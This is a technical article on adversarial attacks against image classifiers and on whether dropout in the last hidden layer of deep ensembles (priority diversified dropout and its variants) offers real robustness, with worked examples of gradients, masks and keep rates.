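# Dropout in the final layers of deep ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples

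## Adversarial examples, ensembles and dropout

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set bound, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Neural networks that classify images are the best-studied case. A photograph that looks unchanged to a person can receive a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences since Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013. One family of defences averages the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, in the hope that a change that fools one will not fool the others.

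That hope depends on the networks being different. In *Adversarial Defence by Diversified Simultaneous Training of Deep Ensembles*, Huang, Ke and colleagues (2021) proposed making them differ through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Their version, priority diversified dropout (PDD), acts on the last hidden layer of each network. Wu and colleagues proposed a smoother variant, Laplace priority dropout (LPD), in 2023.

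### The attacker's problem

Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, its correct label y, and a network with parameters θ. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on that label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by changing x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation:

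$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, and the perturbation bound ε is the most that any single pixel value can change. If the network mislabels x + δ, then x + δ is an adversarial example. The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy, since a high loss usually, but not always, means the label is wrong.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of ε = 0.02 lets each value change by about 5 steps (0.02 × 255 = 5.1). Huang and colleagues use this bound in several of their main tests and note that it already leaves visible traces on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in 100 classes. Many other evaluations allow 8/255, or about 0.031. Some attacks instead limit the Euclidean length of δ (the L2 norm) or the number of changed pixels (L0), and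 bounds under different norms are hard to compare.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. A perturbation δ shifts the weighted sum w·x by w·δ. If the attacker sets each entry of δ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of the corresponding weight, the shift is εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. A CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs, so at ε = 0.02 the sum shifts by about 61m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

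### Three standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows directly from that argument. It computes the input gradient, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, and takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network to compute an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise a network's error rate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 89.4%, with the change to each pixel limited to ε = 0.25.

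Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The projection Π moves any pixel outside the bound to the nearest permitted value, so a pixel that began at 0.50 stays between 0.48 and 0.52 when ε is 0.02. PGD usually starts at a random point inside the bound; the basic iterative method (BIM) is the same procedure started from the image itself. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they tested single networks, and the loss surface of an ensemble trained to have conflicting gradients may be rougher.

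The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) minimise the squared length of δ plus a constant c times a penalty f. In the variant that accepts any wrong label, f is positive as long as the correct label has the highest logit (the raw score for a class, before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities). Using logits helps because the loss of a very confident network is almost flat around the image. A change of variables keeps the pixels between 0 and 1, and a binary search finds a suitable c. The attack is slow to run. When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes CW as generally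 stronger than FGSM and needing more computation.

Withstanding these attacks does not prove that a network is safe. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attack, is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack can lower it.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute its gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attacker knows the defence, but not the outcome of any random draws the defence makes at test time.

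A transfer attack needs much less, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and uses them on the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split the MNIST training data into five sets with no images in common and trained one network on each. For every pair of networks, at least 49% of the adversarial examples made for one also fooled the other. The same team made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google mislabel 96% and 89% of adversarial inputs, respectively, using a substitute trained with only 800 queries.

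Transfer attacks are nevertheless weaker than white-box attacks. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and 64% under transfer attacks. A white-box attacker can also run any transfer attack, so if a defence does worse against transfer attacks than white-box attacks, the white-box attacks were probably badly run.

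### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of K separately parameterised networks, its members. In the recipe of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the members share an architecture and a training set and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. The ensemble averages their predicted probabilities:

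$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)$$

Suppose three members of an ensemble assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the correct label, for an average of 0.8. An attack that drives the first member down to 0.05 leaves an average of 0.52, and the ensemble still answers correctly. If the same perturbation also takes the second member down to 0.05, the average drops to 0.27 and the ensemble will probably answer incorrectly. Averaging can also give a different answer from majority voting. If two members give the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.30, and the third gives that wrong label 1.0, the correct label wins the vote, but the wrong label has the higher average, 0.53 to 0.30.

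The defence therefore depends on whether attacks transfer between members, and they do transfer between ordinarily trained members. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST with different random seeds, including different seeds for dropout. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples aimed at all twelve networks and 87.9% of those aimed at only one. According to *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), attacks transfer because networks trained on the same images tend to learn the same "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can alter.

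### Ensemble defences before 2021

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018) were more hopeful in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*. They presented their work, which first circulated in 2017, as the first to use ensembles as the sole defence. On CIFAR-10, BIM at ε = 0.02 reduced a single network's accuracy to 12%, while an ensemble of ten kept 52% when the attack followed one member's gradient. When the attack followed the average gradient of all ten members, the ensemble's accuracy was higher, at 68%, even though an attacker with more information should not do worse. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the members' gradients pointed towards different maxima and interfered with one another. If so, the 68% is due more to the weakness of the attack than to the robustness of the ensemble.

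Later work tried to create diversity on purpose. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), which trains all members together and makes them disagree about the wrong classes only. For each training image, ADP removes the correct label from every member's prediction, scales what remains to length 1, and places the resulting vectors side by side in a matrix M. The diversity is

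$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

which equals the squared volume that the vectors span. It is 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. Training minimises the members' summed cross-entropy minus α times the entropy of the averaged prediction and minus β times log ED.

For example, if training works as intended, three members classifying an image of a dog into ten classes might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. One spreads the remaining 0.3 over car, frog and ship, another over plane, truck and cat, and the last over bird, deer and horse. All three predict "dog", and no wrong class is the runner-up for more than one of them. The entropy term is necessary because ED depends only on the directions of the vectors. Pang and colleagues proved that without this term, the optimum gives the correct label probability 1, which leaves no probability to spread over the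 wrong classes.

On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the accuracy of a three-member ensemble under ten-step PGD at ε = 0.02 from 6.6% to 30.4%, although stronger attacks later undid most gains of this kind. On CIFAR-100, at ε = 0.01, accuracy rose only from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attributed the smaller gain to the number of classes, because the leftover probability, divided among 99 wrong labels, becomes too small to shape well in training. Because of this weakness, Huang and colleagues chose to diversify the networks' internal features instead of their predictions.

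### Dropout and the last hidden layer

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting. For each training case, dropout switches off a random half of the units in a layer, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. The random pattern of zeros and ones that sets which units are off and on is called the mask, and the probability that a unit stays on is the keep rate.

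In a small example, a layer has four units with activations 2, 0.5, 1 and 3, which feed a class score through the weights 1, 2, −1 and 0.5. With every unit on, the score is 2 + 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 3.5. At a keep rate of 0.5, the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) leaves 2 − 1 = 1. Common implementations divide by the keep rate to make up for the missing units, which gives 2. The opposite mask, (0, 1, 0, 1), leaves 2.5 and so gives 5. The average of these two scores is 3.5, as is the average over all sixteen possible masks. Ordinary dropout is off at test time, and the full layer's score is used in place of that average.

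Each dropout mask selects a smaller network within the full one, so *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) treats dropout as a way to train an ensemble of exponentially many networks with little computation. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble, these networks all share one set of weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that ordinary dropout did not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

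The members in the main experiments of Huang and colleagues are ResNet-18 networks, a standard image classifier with 18 layers of weights:

image → 1 convolutional layer → 8 residual blocks of 2 convolutional layers each → average pooling → **512 features** → linear classifier → softmax

A residual block adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The pooling step reduces each of 512 feature maps to a single number. These 512 numbers form the last hidden layer, and the linear classifier turns them into one logit per class. PDD applies its masks to the 512 numbers, and each ensemble member keeps a different range of activation strengths with high probability.

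### The argument for the defence

The case for expecting protection from such masks comes down to a chain of four claims.

1. Different masks during training lead the members to rely on different features.
2. Members that rely on different features have different input gradients.
3. When the input gradients differ, no single small perturbation fools most of the members.
4. The ensemble therefore resists attacks that follow gradients.

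Each link needs its own test, because each can fail while the others hold. Different features do not guarantee different gradients. One member might compute the features x₁ and x₂ and add them, while another computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and uses only the first. Both produce the score x₁ + x₂, so their input gradients are the same. In addition to dropout, Huang and colleagues use a training penalty on the similarity of the members' gradients, which they call dispersed ensemble gradients (DEG). Even if the gradients differ, a perturbation that goes partly along each of them may still make the ensemble misclassify the input.

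When a defence resists gradient-based attacks without being robust, the usual reason is gradient masking. Its gradients no longer point usefully towards adversarial examples, although such examples still exist within the perturbation bound. PGD then fails, and robust accuracy looks high until a different attack succeeds.

Masked gradients are a common problem. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on them; they broke six of these completely and one partially. A more recent case is a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network, as a kind of ensemble. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at ε = 8/255, largely by computing the attack on a version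 that took a plain average of the layers' predictions. Deep ensembles of the kind Huang and colleagues train already use a plain average, so this change would make no difference to them. But when members are trained to have dispersed gradients, those gradients can still counteract one another during an attack, as Strauss and colleagues suspected happened in their ensembles. A ten-step PGD attack may then fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

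## What dropout in the last hidden layer can change

Anyone who builds such a defence has to decide, before choosing keep rates, whether to put many masks on one network or train several separate networks, and whether to leave the masks on after training. One network with many masks needs much less memory and computation, because changing a mask adds almost nothing, while three ResNet-18 members need three times as much of both as one. Huang and colleagues nevertheless train separate members. The algebra of the last layer shows why using many masks on one network would offer little protection.

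### The input gradient under a mask

Let h(x) be the vector of 512 features, m the mask, W the weights of the linear classifier (one row per class) and b its biases. The logits are

$$z = W(m \odot h(x)) + b$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let p be the softmax probabilities, and write the correct label y as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is then p − y. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes this back to the features, and the mask sets the entries of switched-off units to zero. The last factor is the Jacobian J of h, a table that holds the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel value. The result is the input gradient:

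$$\nabla_x L = J^\top\left(m \odot W^\top(p-y)\right)$$

Each row of J is the direction in pixel space that raises one feature fastest, and the input gradient is a weighted sum of these 512 directions. A different mask removes some directions from the sum and changes the weights of the others, since p also depends on the mask, but it cannot add a direction that is not a row of J.

A simple calculation shows roughly how far apart the gradients under two masks can be. Suppose the rows of J are orthogonal and contribute equally, and p hardly changes between masks. Two random masks with keep rate q then produce gradients with a cosine similarity of about q. For q = 0.5, the angle between them is about 60°, and each is only about 45° from the full network's gradient. An attacker who follows the full network's gradient therefore makes progress under both masks. The angles are smaller if the rows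 tend to point the same way.

The attacker can also target the features directly. Suppose x is a picture of a dog, x′ is a picture of a cat, and the attacker finds a perturbation δ for which h(x + δ) = h(x′). Because the mask is applied after h is computed, the network gives the same output for the altered dog picture as for the cat picture under any given mask.

The attacker does not need an exact match. Suppose that after an attack, 300 of the 512 units each add one point to a wrong class's lead over the correct class, and the other 212 each subtract one. With every unit on, the wrong class leads by 88 points. At a keep rate of 0.5, with the usual division by the keep rate, the lead varies from mask to mask with a standard deviation of about 23, so the correct class wins under roughly one mask in 20,000. If a weaker attack left a lead of only 10 points, about a third of the masks would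 give the right answer. Random masks can therefore correct the classification of images that an attack has barely pushed over the decision boundary, but the attacker can counter this by pushing the images a little further.

Separate members do not share this weak point. Member k has its own features, its own classifier and its own Jacobian Jₖ, so its input gradient gₖ is a sum of different directions. The loss of the averaged prediction has the gradient

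$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k r_k\, g_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{p_k(y \mid x)}{\sum_j p_j(y \mid x)}$$

which gives most weight to the members that are still confident of the correct label. If three members give that label probabilities of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.7, the first gets about 3% of the weight and the attack concentrates on the other two.

A perturbation that gives one member cat features won't necessarily do the same to another, but it could. Three members have 1,536 features in total and a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so judging by these counts alone, one perturbation could match all the features. Whether it could do so within a small perturbation bound depends on what the members have learned.

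In *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, Wu, Huang and colleagues added up the lengths of three members' input gradients on CIFAR-10 images. The median sum was 0.07 for ordinarily trained members and 0.0000074 for members trained with PDD. Switching off nine tenths of the units at random would shorten a gradient by a factor of perhaps three to ten, far less than the measured factor of about 10,000. According to the formula, most of the shrinkage must therefore come from J or from p − y, which is almost zero when a member is very sure of the correct label.

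### Averaging over masks

A builder might still hope to gain something by drawing a fresh mask for every query, so that the attacker never knows which one is in force. In the last hidden layer this hides very little. The logits are linear in the mask, so if every unit has the same keep rate q whatever the input, their average over all masks is

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = W(\mathbb{E}[m] \odot h(x)) + b = q\,W h(x) + b$$

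With the usual division by the keep rate, the average output over the masks is Wh(x) + b, the output of the network with every unit on. This is why the sixteen masks in the earlier four-unit example averaged to the full score of 3.5. An attacker can therefore attack the average exactly by switching the masks off and attacking the plain network.

Averaging logits is not quite the same as averaging probabilities, because softmax is not linear. The softmax of the average logits is the geometric mean of the probabilities under all the masks, rescaled to sum to 1. An attacker who wants the gradient of the average loss instead has to sample masks, but sampling is cheap here. For S masks, the average gradient is

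$$J^\top\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_s \odot W^\top(p_s-y)\right)$$

J is outside the sum, so the convolutional layers need only one forward and one backward pass, however many masks the attacker uses. With 100 masks and 100 classes, computing all the logits takes about 5 million multiplications. Dropout earlier in the network is harder for the attacker to average over, because the layers after the mask are nonlinear. The average then has no such simple form, and each new mask needs a new pass through those layers.

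### Keep rates that depend on the activations

PDD's keep rates depend on the activations, and therefore on the input, which violates one assumption of this calculation. The average logits become W(q(h) ⊙ h) + b, where q(h) is the vector of the units' keep rates. An attacker who knows how PDD sets these rates can still compute this average, but it no longer equals the output of the plain network.

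PDD also makes the gradient harder to use. If a unit's keep rate q(h) depends only on its own activation h, its average contribution is q(h)·h, with derivative q(h) + h·q′(h). In PDD the keep rate is constant within each range of activations and jumps at the edges, from 0.9 inside the member's preferred range to at most 0.1 outside. So q′ is zero within each range and undefined at the jumps, and automatic differentiation ignores the jumps.

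If a unit's activation falls from 1.02 to 0.98, it crosses the lower edge of the preferred range at 1. Its average contribution then drops from 0.92 to less than 0.10, although the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.04. This jump makes gradient attacks less accurate, but an attacker can also exploit it, because a tiny change in the features can produce a large change in the output.

Attackers usually get around steps of this kind as Athalye and colleagues do, by running the defence unchanged in the forward direction and replacing the step with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used this method on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 to 0%. An attack designed by the defenders had left it at 50%. The same substitution should work on PDD's keep rates.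 LPD's keep rate falls off more gradually, although it is computed from activations rounded to steps of 0.1.

Dividing each surviving activation by its own keep rate would restore the average to h(x) and remove the complication. The PDD algorithm published by Huang and colleagues does not include this step.

All this matters only if the masks stay on after training, and the two central papers are unclear on this point. Huang and colleagues write that PDD makes the activations sparse "at training time" but do not specify what happens at test time. Wu and colleagues remark that an earlier pruning method "is also applied at test time", which implies that PDD and LPD are not. On that reading, the finished ensemble is deterministic and the attacker has no masks to average over. If the masks did stay on during the reported tests, someone would need to repeat those tests with gradients averaged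 over the masks, because neither paper reports such an attack.

### Randomness at test time as a defence

The pruning method that Wu and colleagues had in mind is the best-known attempt to defend a network with dropout-like randomness. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory, where a player facing an opponent who knows the player's strategy often does best to randomise. In every layer, their method draws r units at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the size of the activations:

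$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

A unit stays on if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The method divides each surviving unit's activation by this probability.

With activations of 2, 0.5, 1 and 3 and four draws, the units' chances of staying on are 0.77, 0.27, 0.49 and 0.92. The method divides each surviving activation by that unit's chance of staying on, so the weakest unit's activation rises from 0.5 to about 1.8 if it survives. Strong units usually stay on, and the division keeps every unit's average activation unchanged, so the method can be applied to a trained network without retraining.

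Dhillon and colleagues tested pruning mainly against FGSM. Their unprotected CIFAR-10 network fell from 89.8% accuracy to 56.4% when each pixel value could change by 2 steps out of 255. Pruning improved on this. Adding it to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points at much larger perturbations of 16 and 32 steps.

Athalye and colleagues then made a small change to the attack that brought the pruned network's accuracy down to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. The gradient under one random mask is the average gradient plus noise, and an attack that uses only the gradient's signs takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction wherever the noise flips a sign. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about three. This is a case of expectation over transformation,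 in which the attacker maximises the average loss over the defence's random choices. They also had to stop the gradients from exploding, which happened because the defence divides by probabilities that can be close to zero. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

Ordinary dropout has done no better. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes defensive dropout, which switches units off regardless of their activations in both training and testing, possibly at different rates. Dhillon and colleagues tried dropout only at test time on an already trained network, only in training, and in both. None of these made the network more robust than the plain one, and adding dropout to a trained network made accuracy fall quickly at larger perturbations. They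 suspected that training with dropout pushes the network towards computing nearly the same function under every mask. Dropout is meant to do this when it is used to reduce overfitting, but an ensemble defence needs the masks to produce different functions.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) ran around 2,200 experiments with FGSM, BIM and PGD on networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. Training with a dropout probability of 0.5 also made only a marginal difference to the success of the attacks. The deepest networks, with five hidden layers, did slightly better with dropout, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. These were single networks with at most 123 input features, so the result provides little evidence about ensembles in which each member gets its own kind of mask.

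Choosing whole layers at random has held up somewhat better, at least against the attacks its designers tried. In *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained two sets of weights for every layer of a ResNet-50. At test time, their system picks one of the two at random for each layer and averages the predictions of ten networks assembled this way. Their stated aim was to hide the gradient. The system kept 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker ran PGD on one randomly assembled network, but 60.2% when the attacker used fifteen, so almost eleven points of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack. Accuracy was already down to 60.9% when the attacker used ten networks, so using many more than fifteen would probably not have changed much. But the attack took only ten steps, and the perturbation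 bound was equivalent to ε = 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a third of the smaller bound at which stochastic activation pruning collapsed.

A defender also cannot rule out gradient masking by checking for its typical signs. Many researchers check for five such signs and treat a clean result as proof that there is no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs do not cover every case, particularly defences that inject random noise.

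### Choosing one classifier at random

There is still a theoretical case for randomness in systems that pick one classifier at random for each query. It holds even if the attacker knows everything except which classifier will be picked.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat defence as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to perturb each image. They penalize the attacker slightly for perturbing images, so an attacker who cannot change the label leaves the image alone. With this penalty, they prove that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are each the best reply to the other, so if a defender chooses the best classifier against one attack, a different attack will work better against that classifier.

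In their second theorem, the defender mixes any given classifier with a second one that does best on images altered by the best attack on the first. Using the first classifier most of the time and the second otherwise gives a strictly lower worst-case error, after the penalty, than using the first alone. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement, and it assumes that the attacker does not randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise and proves that the game has no duality gap. This means that the highest error the attacker can guarantee equals the lowest error to which the defender can limit the attacker, so approximate equilibria always exist.

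Pinot and colleagues tested the idea by adversarially training one network, training a second on adversarial examples aimed at the first, and using the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the pair kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack on the average loss, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

A network with random dropout masks also chooses among classifiers at random, but the theorem gives little reason to expect this to help against attacks. The gain in the theorem comes from adding a classifier that resists the attacks that work on the first one. Random masks don't provide such a classifier when they share the same features, because a perturbation that corrupts those features tends to work under nearly all the masks.

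The experimental gain did not last either. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proved that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples against a randomly chosen classifier, even when the classifiers are linear. In the linear case, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the classifiers' weight vectors, so PGD in effect attacks a blended classifier that the system may never use.

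In a small example of the problem, an input has two coordinates. Classifier A is correct if the first is positive, classifier B is correct if the second is positive, and the system uses each half the time. The input is (0.9, 0.9), and the attacker may move it by a distance of 1. Moving it to (−0.1, 0.9) fools A and so halves the accuracy. The gradient of the average loss points diagonally, and following it leads to about (0.19, 0.19), where both classifiers are still right. The average cross-entropy is nonetheless higher there, at 0.60 compared with 0.54 at (−0.1, 0.9). More steps or more random draws would therefore not help, because the attacker is maximising the average loss rather than the error rate.

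Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each, it moves the perturbation towards the nearest point that fools that classifier, and it keeps the move if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. They ran it on CIFAR-10 against pairs of networks trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues, in five architectures. Every pair was less robust under ARC than a single adversarially trained network, although every pair had looked clearly more robust under PGD.

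They also warn that training networks to have dissimilar input gradients can artificially raise the measured robustness of such a system. This warning is relevant to DEG, which trains its members this way. However, the proof does not carry over directly to the ensembles of Huang and colleagues, which average their members' predictions instead of choosing among members. PGD on the loss of the averaged prediction at least attacks the function that the system uses.

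Averaging and random choice also differ in which inputs they protect, so neither is better for every input. If the system in the example added up the two classifiers' scores, the input (0.9, 0.9) would be safe, because no move of length 1 makes the sum of the coordinates negative. At (0.3, 1.0), the diagonal move makes the sum negative, so the averaged system is always wrong. A random choice between A and B would still be right half the time, since no single move of length 1 fools both. An averaging ensemble is easier to test because its behaviour is deterministic.

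### Masks compared with separate networks

Research on transfer attacks offers an indirect way to compare the diversity of dropout masks with that of separate networks. An attacker can compute a perturbation on several substitute models at once. The more these models differ, the less the perturbation depends on the quirks of any one, and the better it should transfer.

An attacker can make substitute models from one network by applying dropout throughout it and randomly perturbing its skip connections (the paths that add a block's input to its output). This gives any number of variants, called ghost networks, without further training. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared ghost networks with other ensemble attacks on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255. Attacks computed on four separately trained networks succeeded 66.8% of the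 time on average, compared with 43.9% for attacks computed on ghost networks.

That comparison is biased towards the four networks, because the targets in the average include those same four. The results on three vision transformers are fairer, because none of the substitutes was a vision transformer. The table gives the success rates in percent that Wang and colleagues report, along with those for a single substitute, a ResNet-50. All three attacks use a version of BIM with momentum.

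| Substitute | ViT | PiT | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Ghost networks | 18.2 | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| Four separate networks | 32.2 | 52.6 | 67.5 |

Dropout variants improve on a single network, but on all three targets they achieve less than half the improvement that separate networks do. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of ghost networks largely to limited diversity.

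Part of the gap also arises because the four separate networks had different architectures. The members of a PDD ensemble are all ResNet-18s that differ in their starting weights and masks. The figures therefore exaggerate what separate training alone would contribute. On the other hand, ghost networks apply dropout at many layers. Masking only the last hidden layer leaves all the convolutional features shared, so it should produce even less variety.

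### What masks can do during training

If the members are separate and the masks are off at test time, any protection has to come from how the masks affect training. When a mask turns a unit off for an image, no gradient passes through that unit to the weights that feed it. Over many images, the pattern of masks influences which features the convolutional layers learn to compute well.

Ordinary dropout switches off every unit equally often, so it does not steer different ensemble members towards different features. PDD gives each member its own preferred range of activations. It keeps units within that range on 90% of the time and other units on at most 10% of the time, so training corrects the units within the range at least nine times as often. We therefore cannot tell whether PDD works from the poor results of ordinary dropout.

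The argument for PDD still has a gap, because how strongly a unit activates does not show what it responds to. One member could compute exactly the same features as another, but twice as strongly, with classifier weights half as large. The two members would then have identical logits and identical input gradients, since the factor of 2 in J cancels the factor of ½ in W. Yet their activations would lie in different ranges, so each member could satisfy its own preference. Members that start from different random weights are unlikely to become exact copies in this way, but they could come close enough for attacks to transfer. Testing whether PDD members have learned different features therefore requires comparing what their units respond to, as well as how strongly.

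## Setting the keep rates and training the members

PDD and LPD both pool the activations of all members, find the strengths that occur most often, and assign each member a different one as its preferred strength to keep. To count the strengths, PDD sorts them into a few wide intervals, while LPD uses many narrow ones.

### Priority diversified dropout

A unit's activation strength is its output for a given image. In a ResNet-18, each of the 512 features is an average of values that have passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so no strength is below zero. The procedure that Huang and colleagues give for K members is as follows:

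1. Run the training images through all members as far as the last hidden layer and pool the activation strengths.
2. Find the lowest and highest strength in the pool and cut the range between them into M intervals, where M is larger than K.
3. Count the pooled units in each interval and rank the intervals by count.
4. Assign the fullest interval to member 1, the second fullest to member 2, and so on up to member K.
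5. In each member, leave each unit on with the probability given below and set the others to zero.
6. Feed the result to the member's classifier, compute the loss and update the weights.

For a unit of member k whose strength lies in interval m, the keep rate is

$$p_m^{(k)} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m = t_k \\ \beta\left(1 - N_m^{(k)}/C_k\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where tₖ is the interval assigned to member k, Cₖ is the number of units in that member, and N is how many of them lie in interval m. The pooled counts therefore decide which member gets which interval, while the member's own counts set the keep rates outside it. Huang and colleagues use α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 in all their experiments. They chose M by trial, usually 10 for three members and 20 for five.

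Suppose that three members have 512 units each, that strengths run from 0 to 5, and that the ten intervals are each 0.5 wide. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that all three members have the same counts. The fullest intervals are then the three lowest, and the keep rates are:

| Strength | Units per member | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | 200 | 0.900 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
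| 0.5–1 | 120 | 0.077 | 0.900 | 0.077 |
| 1–1.5 | 80 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.900 |
| 1.5–2 | 50 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 2–5 (six intervals) | 62 | 0.094–0.100 | 0.094–0.100 | 0.094–0.100 |
| Average number of units left on | | 206 | 137 | 104 |

Member 1 keeps the most units, but most of them have low activations. If every unit's activation is at the midpoint of its interval, the surviving activations add up to 17% of the original total in member 1, 23% in member 2 and 25% in member 3. All three members therefore train on a much weaker signal than the full layer would give.

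These numbers depend heavily on how wide the intervals are. With 20 intervals instead of 10, member 1 would keep about 127 units instead of 206. A single extreme activation can matter even more, because it stretches the range that the intervals divide. If one unit in any member reached a strength of 20, each interval would be 2 wide, and the three fullest would hold 450, 58 and 4 units per member. The members would then keep about 411, 58 and 14 units, which leaves member 3 very few to learn from. Huang and colleagues do not mention any step that limits extreme values.

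Anyone implementing PDD also has to guess whether the counts cover an image, a batch or an epoch, because the published algorithm is described only as running "in a training period". The pool contains one strength per unit, which suggests one image at a time, since a batch of 64 images would supply 64 strengths per unit. The choice matters for images that activate the whole layer unusually strongly. Such an image has its own low, middle and high intervals if it is counted alone, but if it is counted with the rest of its batch, most of its units fall in the upper intervals and all three members drop them about 90% of the time.

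### Where the counting came from

PDD grew out of a dropout method for single networks that Zhiwei Ke and Yi Wang also worked on. In *Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2020) sorted the features of a ResNet-18 into 25 intervals of equal width. They dropped features in the fullest interval with probability 0.1, rising towards 0.9 for nearly empty intervals. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 76.8%, compared with 75.6% for ordinary dropout. The improvement largely disappeared when they reversed the rule so that the fullest intervals lost the largest share of their features.

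PDD keeps the original rule for one interval per member and reverses it for all the others, where a higher count means a lower keep rate. The reversal has little effect because β is small. In the example above, it only moves the keep rate between 0.061 and 0.100.

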